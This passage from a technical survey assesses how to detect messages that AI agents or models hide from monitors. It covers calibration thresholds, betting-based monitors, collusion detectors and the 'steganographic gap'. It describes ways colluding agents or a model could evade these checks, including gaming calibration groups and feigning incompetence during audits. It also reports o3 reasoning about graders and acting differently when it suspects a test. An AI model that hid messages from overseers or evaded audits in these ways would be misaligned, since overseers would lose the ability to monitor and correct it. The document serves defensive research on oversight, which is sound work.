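*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that unwanted items in the calibration set make a test too cautious whenever they tend to score higher than the rest. Across six image datasets, when 5% of the calibration set was contaminated, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4%, below the 1% target. A clean calibration set would have nearly doubled the detection rate.

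Deleting the highest-scoring items without checking them also removes innocent ones, and it raised the false-positive rate to 3.6%. Bashari and colleagues did better by having someone label the 50 highest-scoring items and deleting only the real outliers, which recovered most of the lost detection power. Labeling is harder for hidden text because people can label images by eye but can't identify a well-hidden message by reading it. A company that logged its random seeds could check its 50 highest-scoring messages by replay, but the procurement platform couldn't.

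Contamination can also increase false alarms if stego text scores lower than innocent text, for example because the scoring model assigns it unusually high probability. If 500 of the 999 calibration messages were low-scoring stego text, the threshold would be the tenth-highest of only 499 innocent scores, and the false-positive rate would double to 2%.

### A threshold for each kind of message

A tester can reduce some of these errors by calibrating each kind of message separately. The ranking argument also works within a group, as *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves. Groups could be based on the task, the tools an agent used, or the entropy that the scoring model predicts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention a companion paper that does this for seed-based replay, adjusting the alarm so that innocent tokens have about the same false-positive rate at every entropy level.

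Setting the threshold from past traffic takes a lot of data. Twenty tasks at five entropy levels make 100 groups. A false-alarm target of one in a thousand requires at least 999 innocent messages in each group, or about 100,000 in total, because with 999 the threshold is already the highest score in the group. Rare tasks may take months to supply enough messages, and a new tool starts with none.

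The sender may also influence which group a message falls into. Colluding agents could favour tasks such as quoting private documents, where innocent scores vary widely and the threshold is therefore high. The false-positive guarantee still holds for innocent senders, but the detection rate measured on ordinary tasks no longer applies. If an outsider can choose an agent's prompts after learning how the tester calibrated the threshold, the guarantee may fail even for innocent replies. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* explicitly excludes queries chosen this way.

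### Betting against innocence

A leak may be too faint to show in a single response, so an operator needs to combine evidence from many. Repeating a test with a 1% false-positive rate doesn't work, because an innocent server has a 63% chance of at least one alarm in 100 independent responses. Combining conformal p-values can fail too. A message's conformal p-value is its rank from the top among itself and the $n$ calibration messages, divided by $n+1$, so a low value is suspicious. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, can have a false-positive rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when there are three times as many new messages as calibration messages. This happens because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set affects them together.

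In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed an alternative for operators who can replay responses with the recorded seed, which fixes the token an honest server should return. Their method, called an e-process, is a running bet against the server's innocence. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each response:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}}\,\big[1 + \lambda(A - q)\big]$$

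Here $A$ is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often innocent responses contain one. The monitor sets the size of the bet, $\lambda$, before it processes the response.

Suppose $q$ is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 5. A suspicious response multiplies the stake by 5.5, and any other response halves it. If the server is innocent and 10% of its responses look suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet has no expected profit. If half the responses are suspicious, the stake typically passes 200 after about ten responses in total.

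The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a bet that starts at 1 and has no expected profit has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, so the operator can check after every response. The method also allows a 0.5% chance that calibration underestimated an innocent rate, so the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 1%.

Innocent servers also return a wrong token 0.40% to 1.75% of the time, so the monitor makes seven bets and averages the stakes. One bet is on any mismatch, and the other six are on mismatches at increasingly wide margins. For each of four models, the margins come from 125 innocent responses and the seven values of $q$ come from another 125.

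With only 125 calibration responses, $q$ has to be set high. Even an event that never occurred in them gets a $q$ of about 5.6%. If a leak triggers that event in only 5% of responses, a bet on it has no expected profit.

The table shows how long the monitor took to catch the simulated intruder without the seed, and the share of 250-response streams in which it caught the one with the seed.

| Model | No seed: median responses to alarm | With seed: slowest leak caught | With seed: fastest leak caught |
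|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% (0.007 bits per token) | 100% (0.036) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% (0.010) | 1.7% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% (0.010) | 100% (0.047) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.030) |

In every stream, the monitor detected the intruder that lacked the seed, and it raised no false alarms. At the estimated leak rates, that intruder would still have sent roughly 130 to 740 bits by the time of the median alarm, enough for a short encryption key.

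An intruder who had the seed was much harder to catch, especially on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their innocent mismatches more often had wide margins, which raised the values of $q$ and reduced the monitor's advantage.

The 1% limit depends on what the researchers call a calibration-transfer assumption, that the rates measured during calibration still hold during monitoring. In practice, the mix of prompts, the model, the hardware and the software must all stay the same. The calibration responses must also come from a period when the operator knew the server was clean.

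This assumption was easy to meet in the experiment because calibration and test prompts came from the same collection of chats, none longer than 512 tokens, and the server handled one request at a time. A busy server running agents with long tool results could have quite different innocent rates.

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers built the 1,000 streams for each setting by resampling the same 250 test responses, so the streams aren't independent.

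### Agents from different organisations

The procurement platform has no seeds or weights. In August 2026, Ghanem proposed a detector that uses only what the platform can observe. It calibrates on control episodes, which are complete runs of the market or other task with agents known not to be colluding.

For each episode, the detector measures five signals:

- how strongly agents' messages predict outcomes, such as who wins, across repeated runs
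- whether the results change when the tester shuffles the agents' identities
- how far word frequencies depart from normal text for that context
- the timing of messages and actions
- patterns in tool calls

A trained classifier combines the signals into one score. The alarm threshold is a high percentile of the control scores, chosen to meet a fixed false-positive rate. Combining signals makes hiding harder, because timing may still reveal agents that disguise their wording.

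The shuffling test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, although its appeal is that it seems to need no model of normal behaviour. Honest suppliers are not interchangeable, because a supplier with lower costs will win more often. Messages also predict the winner in any honest auction where the lowest bid wins. The detector therefore depends on control episodes to measure how strong these patterns are without collusion.

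Good control episodes are hard to get. The platform could run auctions with its own agents, but they might not behave like the suppliers' agents. It could use past auctions, but some of those might have been rigged. It would also need at least 999 episodes for a 0.1% target, and each one is a whole auction. Ghanem's rule takes a plain percentile without the $n+1$ correction, so with only 100 episodes a 1% target would give a false-positive rate of about 2%.

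Nobody yet knows how well this detector works. Ghanem states that all the reported results are placeholders that show the expected pattern and will be replaced once the experiments have been run. Ghanem also expects the detector to perform poorly when agents spread a message over several sessions.

### Ten messages in a million

Even a well-calibrated test can produce mostly false alarms when few messages contain hidden text. A 1% false-positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms per million messages. If ten of those messages contain hidden text and the test catches nine of them, about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

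The false-positive rate would have to be about nine in a million for half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires at least 111,000 calibration scores from innocent text.

Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, can limit the expected share of alarms that are false. But with 999 calibration scores, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. To keep that expected share to 10% in this example, the procedure would need about 900,000 calibration scores, even if every covert message scored higher than every innocent one.

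Counting alarms by sender can help. Suppose 10,000 senders write 100 messages each, and all ten covert messages come from one of them. That sender would trigger about ten alarms, while an innocent sender would average one. If false alarms were independent, an innocent sender would have about a one in a million chance of triggering nine or more. But false alarms tend to cluster by task, as Xiao's results show, so an honest agent that mostly quotes documents could trigger far more than nine.

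## What if the deployed model itself hides the text?

Replay and calibration both assume that the deployed model's usual output contains no hidden text. That assumption fails if training has made the model hide text routinely.

Suppose an innocent version of the timetable assistant would write "leaves" half the time and "departs" the other half. The deployed version writes "leaves" 97% of the time when a private fact in its prompt is true, and "departs" 97% of the time when it is false. An operator replays a reply that contains "leaves". The trusted copy has the same weights and prompt, so it also gives "leaves" a probability of 0.97, a surprisal of 0.04 bits. Under the innocent version, the surprisal would have been 1 bit. Replaying with the recorded seed doesn't help, because the copy produces the same word. If the fact is true in half of all prompts, the two words appear equally often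 in the archive, as they would with the innocent version.

Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case when they say that their scheme doesn't cover a model that reveals its weights as "intended behavior". Replay will pass anything the weights reliably produce, even a leak that nobody at the company wanted, though the phrase suggests that somebody did.

### The circularity argument

Anwar and colleagues, who posted their paper in February 2026 and revised it in April, base their doubts about a reference for written-out reasoning on three premises:

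1. A reference distribution requires samples of innocent reasoning.
2. To label a sample innocent, someone must already be able to tell whether it hides anything, which is the problem the reference was meant to solve.
3. Samples from a different model may not help, because normal reasoning varies between models and training methods.

If all three hold, a tester has nothing to start from.

A tester who trusts the model's weights can compute the reference probabilities by replay, without any labelled text. But when the weights are under suspicion, only the suspected model can compute its probabilities exactly, so replay can't provide a trusted reference. The tester then needs innocent text, or another model to generate it.

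The claim that labelling requires detection is weaker. People can label a text as clean because they know where it came from. A novel printed in 1950 doesn't need to be checked for a language model's code, and a developer may know that one version of a model predates the training that could have taught it to hide text. The developer could be mistaken, but the reasoning isn't circular. The labels also don't have to be perfect. In the earlier calibration example, 20 stego messages among 999 reduced the detection rate to about 48%, a serious but not total loss.

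Normal reasoning clearly varies between models, although part of the evidence that Anwar and colleagues cite has not held up. They cite Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which found that the open model DeepSeek R1 often produced gibberish. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment on the same 100 science questions with a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no sample scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported 29% above 7.

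The new host's version also answered more questions correctly, 40.5% against 36.6%, so the original host had probably set the model up badly. Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that faulty hosting had contaminated the results. The model is therefore no longer an example of one that reasons very differently from others, but the rerun shows that a model's baseline can change with the company that runs it.

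How much this variation matters depends on the hiding scheme. An approximate reference from another model could reveal a crude code but probably not a subtle one, because two copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds diverged by more than ten times as much as the subtler scheme Jiang measured. The circularity argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that anyone can certify an exact reference, but it doesn't rule out a rough one.

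### Strange words and ordinary words

Without a reference, a tester might look for strange text, like the passage from OpenAI's o3 mentioned earlier. That model's reasoning includes phrases such as "parted illusions overshadow marinade illusions".

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of o3's reasoning at different stages of training. It associates words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" with degenerate reasoning, in which the text breaks down. The words that shifted in meaning looked much more ordinary. During training, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to whatever might be checking or grading the model. The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this.

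A detector of odd vocabulary would therefore flag the broken text and miss the shifted meanings. Neither the broken text nor the shifted meanings are good evidence that the model is trying to hide anything. A private shorthand can develop without a motive, much as people's personal notes become hard for others to read. The evaluation group METR had reported that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed a test to other organisations, such as Redwood Research. OpenAI's researchers suggest that this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

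The blog post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that o3 learned to obscure its reasoning because OpenAI penalised it for openly reasoning about cheating. A commenter objects that o3 does well on tests of monitorability, which measure how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning is far easier to read. The objection is stronger because it rests on measurements, whereas the accusation rests on a guess about training that OpenAI hasn't confirmed. The test results also suggest that legibility is a poor guide to how much a monitor can learn.

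### Where a partial reference might come from

An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before some stage of training, is the model most similar to the deployed one. It is a clean reference only if the model began hiding text after that copy was saved, and possibly nobody knows when it began. Harmless training also changes a model a great deal. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave o3 a reason to falsify a log, the share of samples with reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. A likelihood test against the earlier checkpoint would detect the change in either case but wouldn't show which had happened.

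Anthropic has tried using an earlier model differently, in a test that Anwar and colleagues describe. The testers collect reasoning that led the trained model to correct answers and have another model paraphrase it. They then train two copies of the base model (the version from before reinforcement learning), one on the original reasoning and one on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the originals performs better, the exact wording may have carried useful hidden content.

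The test depends on paraphrasing that removes a code and leaves everything else intact. To check this, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to summarise loan applications with the applicant's nationality hidden in the summaries, and to make loan decisions from those summaries. Nationality determined the correct decision, while the financial facts alone gave the right answer only about 70% of the time. They tried six ways of hiding the nationality, two of each type in the table.

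| Where the nationality was hidden | Accuracy on original summaries | After light paraphrasing | After thorough paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording and sentence structure | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Choice and slant of the content | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Light paraphrasing completely removed only one of the six codes. Thorough paraphrasing disrupted four, but according to a judge model, it also introduced factual errors into 16% of the summaries checked. In one, annual expenses became monthly expenses. Neither could remove a signal that was part of the meaning, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. A code may therefore have survived the paraphrasing even if Anthropic's test finds no difference, and any difference it does find may come from damage to the reasoning. The researchers planted these codes, so codes that arise during ordinary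 training might be more fragile.

A separately trained model is less likely to share the deployed model's tendency to hide text, unless its developers trained it on that model's outputs. However, as with any surrogate, its style will also differ more from the deployed model's in harmless ways.

Controlled tasks don't require a second model. The tester gives the suspect model pairs of prompts that differ in one private fact that shouldn't affect the reply, then compares the results. In the timetable example, changing the fact would reduce the frequency of "leaves" from 97% to 3%, a difference that would show up in a few dozen replies. But the tester has to guess which fact matters, and a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In alignment tests of o3, the share of samples whose reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training phase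 that OpenAI studied.

### Measuring what a message is worth

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a message enables its recipient to do, instead of how probable the message is. They compare a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same auditing task with and without the message. If the message helps the Receiver more than the Sentinel, it may contain something the Sentinel can't read.

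Let $U(X)$ be an agent's best achievable score on the task alone, and $U(X,Z)$ its best score when it also has the message $Z$. The usable information in the message is the improvement:

$$I = U(X,Z) - U(X)$$

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two agents' improvements, and the normalised gap divides it by the Receiver's improvement:

$$\Delta_{\text{steg}} = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta_{\text{steg}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

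A normalised gap of 0 means the message helped the Receiver and the Sentinel equally, and 1 means it helped only the Receiver. A negative value means it helped the Sentinel more.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. Copies of the model then answered the problems immediately, with or without that reasoning. The Receiver's version of the reasoning was in plain English, while the researchers enciphered about half the words in the Sentinel's version.

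| Agent | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 32.1% | 90.9% | 58.8 points |
| Sentinel | 32.4% | 67.3% | 34.9 points |

The gap is 23.9 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 0.41, so about 41% of the reasoning's value was unavailable to the Sentinel. The gap was close to zero when no words were enciphered, and the normalised gap was 1 when all of them were.

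These formulas don't use a reference distribution, so the gap can reveal even a perfectly secure message, one that leaves the distribution of the text unchanged. Suppose two bidding agents use such a message to share which of two suppliers should win the next auction. Without the message, the Receiver and the Sentinel would each predict the winner correctly half the time. With it, the Receiver is always right and the Sentinel is still right half the time, so the gap is 50 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, so a single bit can produce a large gap. This advantage is still theoretical, because none of the paper's experiments used a perfectly secure scheme.

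### How the gap behaved in experiments

Anwar and colleagues had to simulate hidden reasoning because they thought current models had only a rudimentary ability to hide their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a related limitation as reassuring.

The cipher experiment was artificial because the Receiver never had to decode anything. To make it more realistic, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models to track a series of coin flips in codewords. One model learned four codewords, one learned two, and one learned none. With the four-codeword model as Receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel had learned no codewords and 0.29 when it had learned two. When the same model played both roles, the gap was about zero.

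The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while planting a backdoor in computer code. The auditing task was to recover the secret input that triggered the backdoor. After 5,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model recovered 87% of the secrets from its own reasoning, the original GPT-4.1 recovered 80%, and GPT-5 recovered 30%. The normalised gap was 0.10 with GPT-4.1 as Sentinel and 0.65 with GPT-5.

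GPT-5 did badly partly because it often returned an empty answer when given enciphered text. These empty answers may have been refusals, in which case the gap reflected refusals as well as an inability to read the cipher.

With 6,000 training examples, the normalised gap for GPT-5 rose to 1.00. Anwar and colleagues take the general upward trend as a sign that the Receiver was getting better at hiding its reasoning. But in this last step the Receiver's success rate fell from 87% to 24%, and the unnormalised gap fell from 56 points to 24. The normalised gap rose because GPT-5 recovered nothing. The published rates are all multiples of 1/85, which suggests as few as 17 test cases run five times each.

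The size of the gap depends on the auditing task. In another test on maths problems, the cipher left the digits unchanged. Even with every word enciphered, the gap for predicting the answer was only 0.7 points, because the Sentinel could read the solution from the numbers. The researchers had also given half of the reasoning samples an extra sentence indicating that the model knew it was being evaluated. When the task was to detect this sentence, the gap was 44.8 points.

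Helping the Sentinel narrowed the gap, as it should. In the coin-flip task, the gap shrank when the Sentinel had more time to reason about the codewords. The researchers also trained a paraphraser to rewrite the four-word model's reasoning so that the Sentinel could use it. This raised the Sentinel's improvement from 3.5 to 48 points without reducing the Receiver's. An operator could use a paraphraser like this to translate suspicious reasoning as well as detect it.

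By design, the gap doesn't count codes that any capable model can read. Anwar and colleagues trained another Qwen model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone according to the applicant's nationality, without mentioning the nationality. The untrained model predicted the loan decision from these summaries as accurately as the trained one, about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap and, by their definition, no steganography. A bank would presumably still want to know about it, and comparing two applications that differ only in nationality should reveal it.

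### A reference agent instead of a reference text

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that any measure of hidden information needs a reference point. They use the Sentinel, and a badly chosen Sentinel causes errors much like those caused by a wrong reference distribution.

If the Sentinel is too weak, ordinary text can look like a code. In one example, the message is a noisy measurement that contains no secret. A Receiver that interprets it properly is right 69% of the time, while a Sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points.

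A weak Sentinel can also cause a test to miss a code. When the researchers repeated the maths experiment with a smaller Qwen model as Sentinel, readable reasoning raised its accuracy from 15% to 93%. The smaller model had more room to improve than the Receiver, so the gap for plain text was −19 points. With a quarter of the words enciphered, the gap was still negative, at −2.5 points. A tester looking for a positive gap would have missed the code, just as a negative offset can hide a message from a surprisal test. A tester who knew that plain text gave −19 would have noticed the change, but finding that figure requires text known to contain no code.

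The loan experiment with six codes is the paper's best evidence that the gap can detect different kinds of hiding, but it also relied on innocent text. The gap was positive for every code, between 27 and 52 points, including the two that survived paraphrasing. However, the researchers had trained the Sentinel on 1,500 summaries that the base model wrote with no instruction to hide anything. The circularity argument overlooks that researchers can know text is innocent from how they produced it, as they did here.

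For one of the formatting codes, the Sentinel was right only 48% of the time, largely because the encoded summaries were longer and more hedged than those in its training. Rewriting the summaries in the Sentinel's own style first raised its accuracy to 65%, so unfamiliar style accounted for about a third of the original 52-point gap from perfect accuracy.

The gap includes Cachin's problem as a special case. Suppose the auditing task is to say whether a text contains a hidden message, when half of the texts do and the Receiver always answers correctly. For a Sentinel with unlimited computing power, the normalised gap is then one minus the total variation distance between the distributions of cover text and stego text. But scoring this task requires labelled examples of both, so the tester would still need a reference distribution.

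A reference agent is still easier to find than a reference text. It only has to use the words about as well as the suspect does, not choose the same ones, so harmless differences in style matter less. But the candidates are much the same as before. An earlier checkpoint is similar in ability but may already be able to read the code, which would make the gap vanish. A separately trained model is less likely to be able to read it but may differ in ability. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several Sentinels, since a gap that persists even with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

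### Messages the gap can miss

A hidden message unrelated to the auditing task produces no gap. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message will go undetected by all of them. Adding tasks can reduce the set of undetected messages but never eliminate it, so testers should choose tasks that match the harms they fear most, such as price-fixing or planting backdoors.

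Missing context can also hide a message's value. Suppose a message indicates whether the correct answer to a yes-or-no question will match a random yes-or-no signal that the Receiver will get later. The Receiver will always answer correctly once it has the signal, but until then the message is useless even to an agent that can decode it, and the gap is zero. An auditor who leaves the signal out of the test will therefore miss the code. Real agents get plenty of information from websites and tools that an auditor may be unable to reproduce. The method will also miss the code if the Receiver waits until after the test to act.

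A Receiver that detects the audit could act as if it couldn't decode the message. Anwar and colleagues point out that ignoring its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious, so the Receiver would have to perform about as well as the Sentinel, without information about which Sentinel the auditor was using. That makes evasion harder, but they didn't test an evasive Receiver.

Rare messages are difficult for the more basic reason that the gap is an average. If a code gives a 50-point advantage but only one message in 100 uses it, the gap is half a point. If the four accuracies are near 50% and the measurements are independent, an auditor would need about 160,000 test cases for a gap that small to be two standard errors from zero.

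All of this requires the auditor to run the Receiver repeatedly, with and without the message, somewhere its actions can't do harm. A company can do that with its own model. The procurement platform sees only the bids each agent submits after reading its messages, so it would need the suppliers to hand over working copies of their agents.
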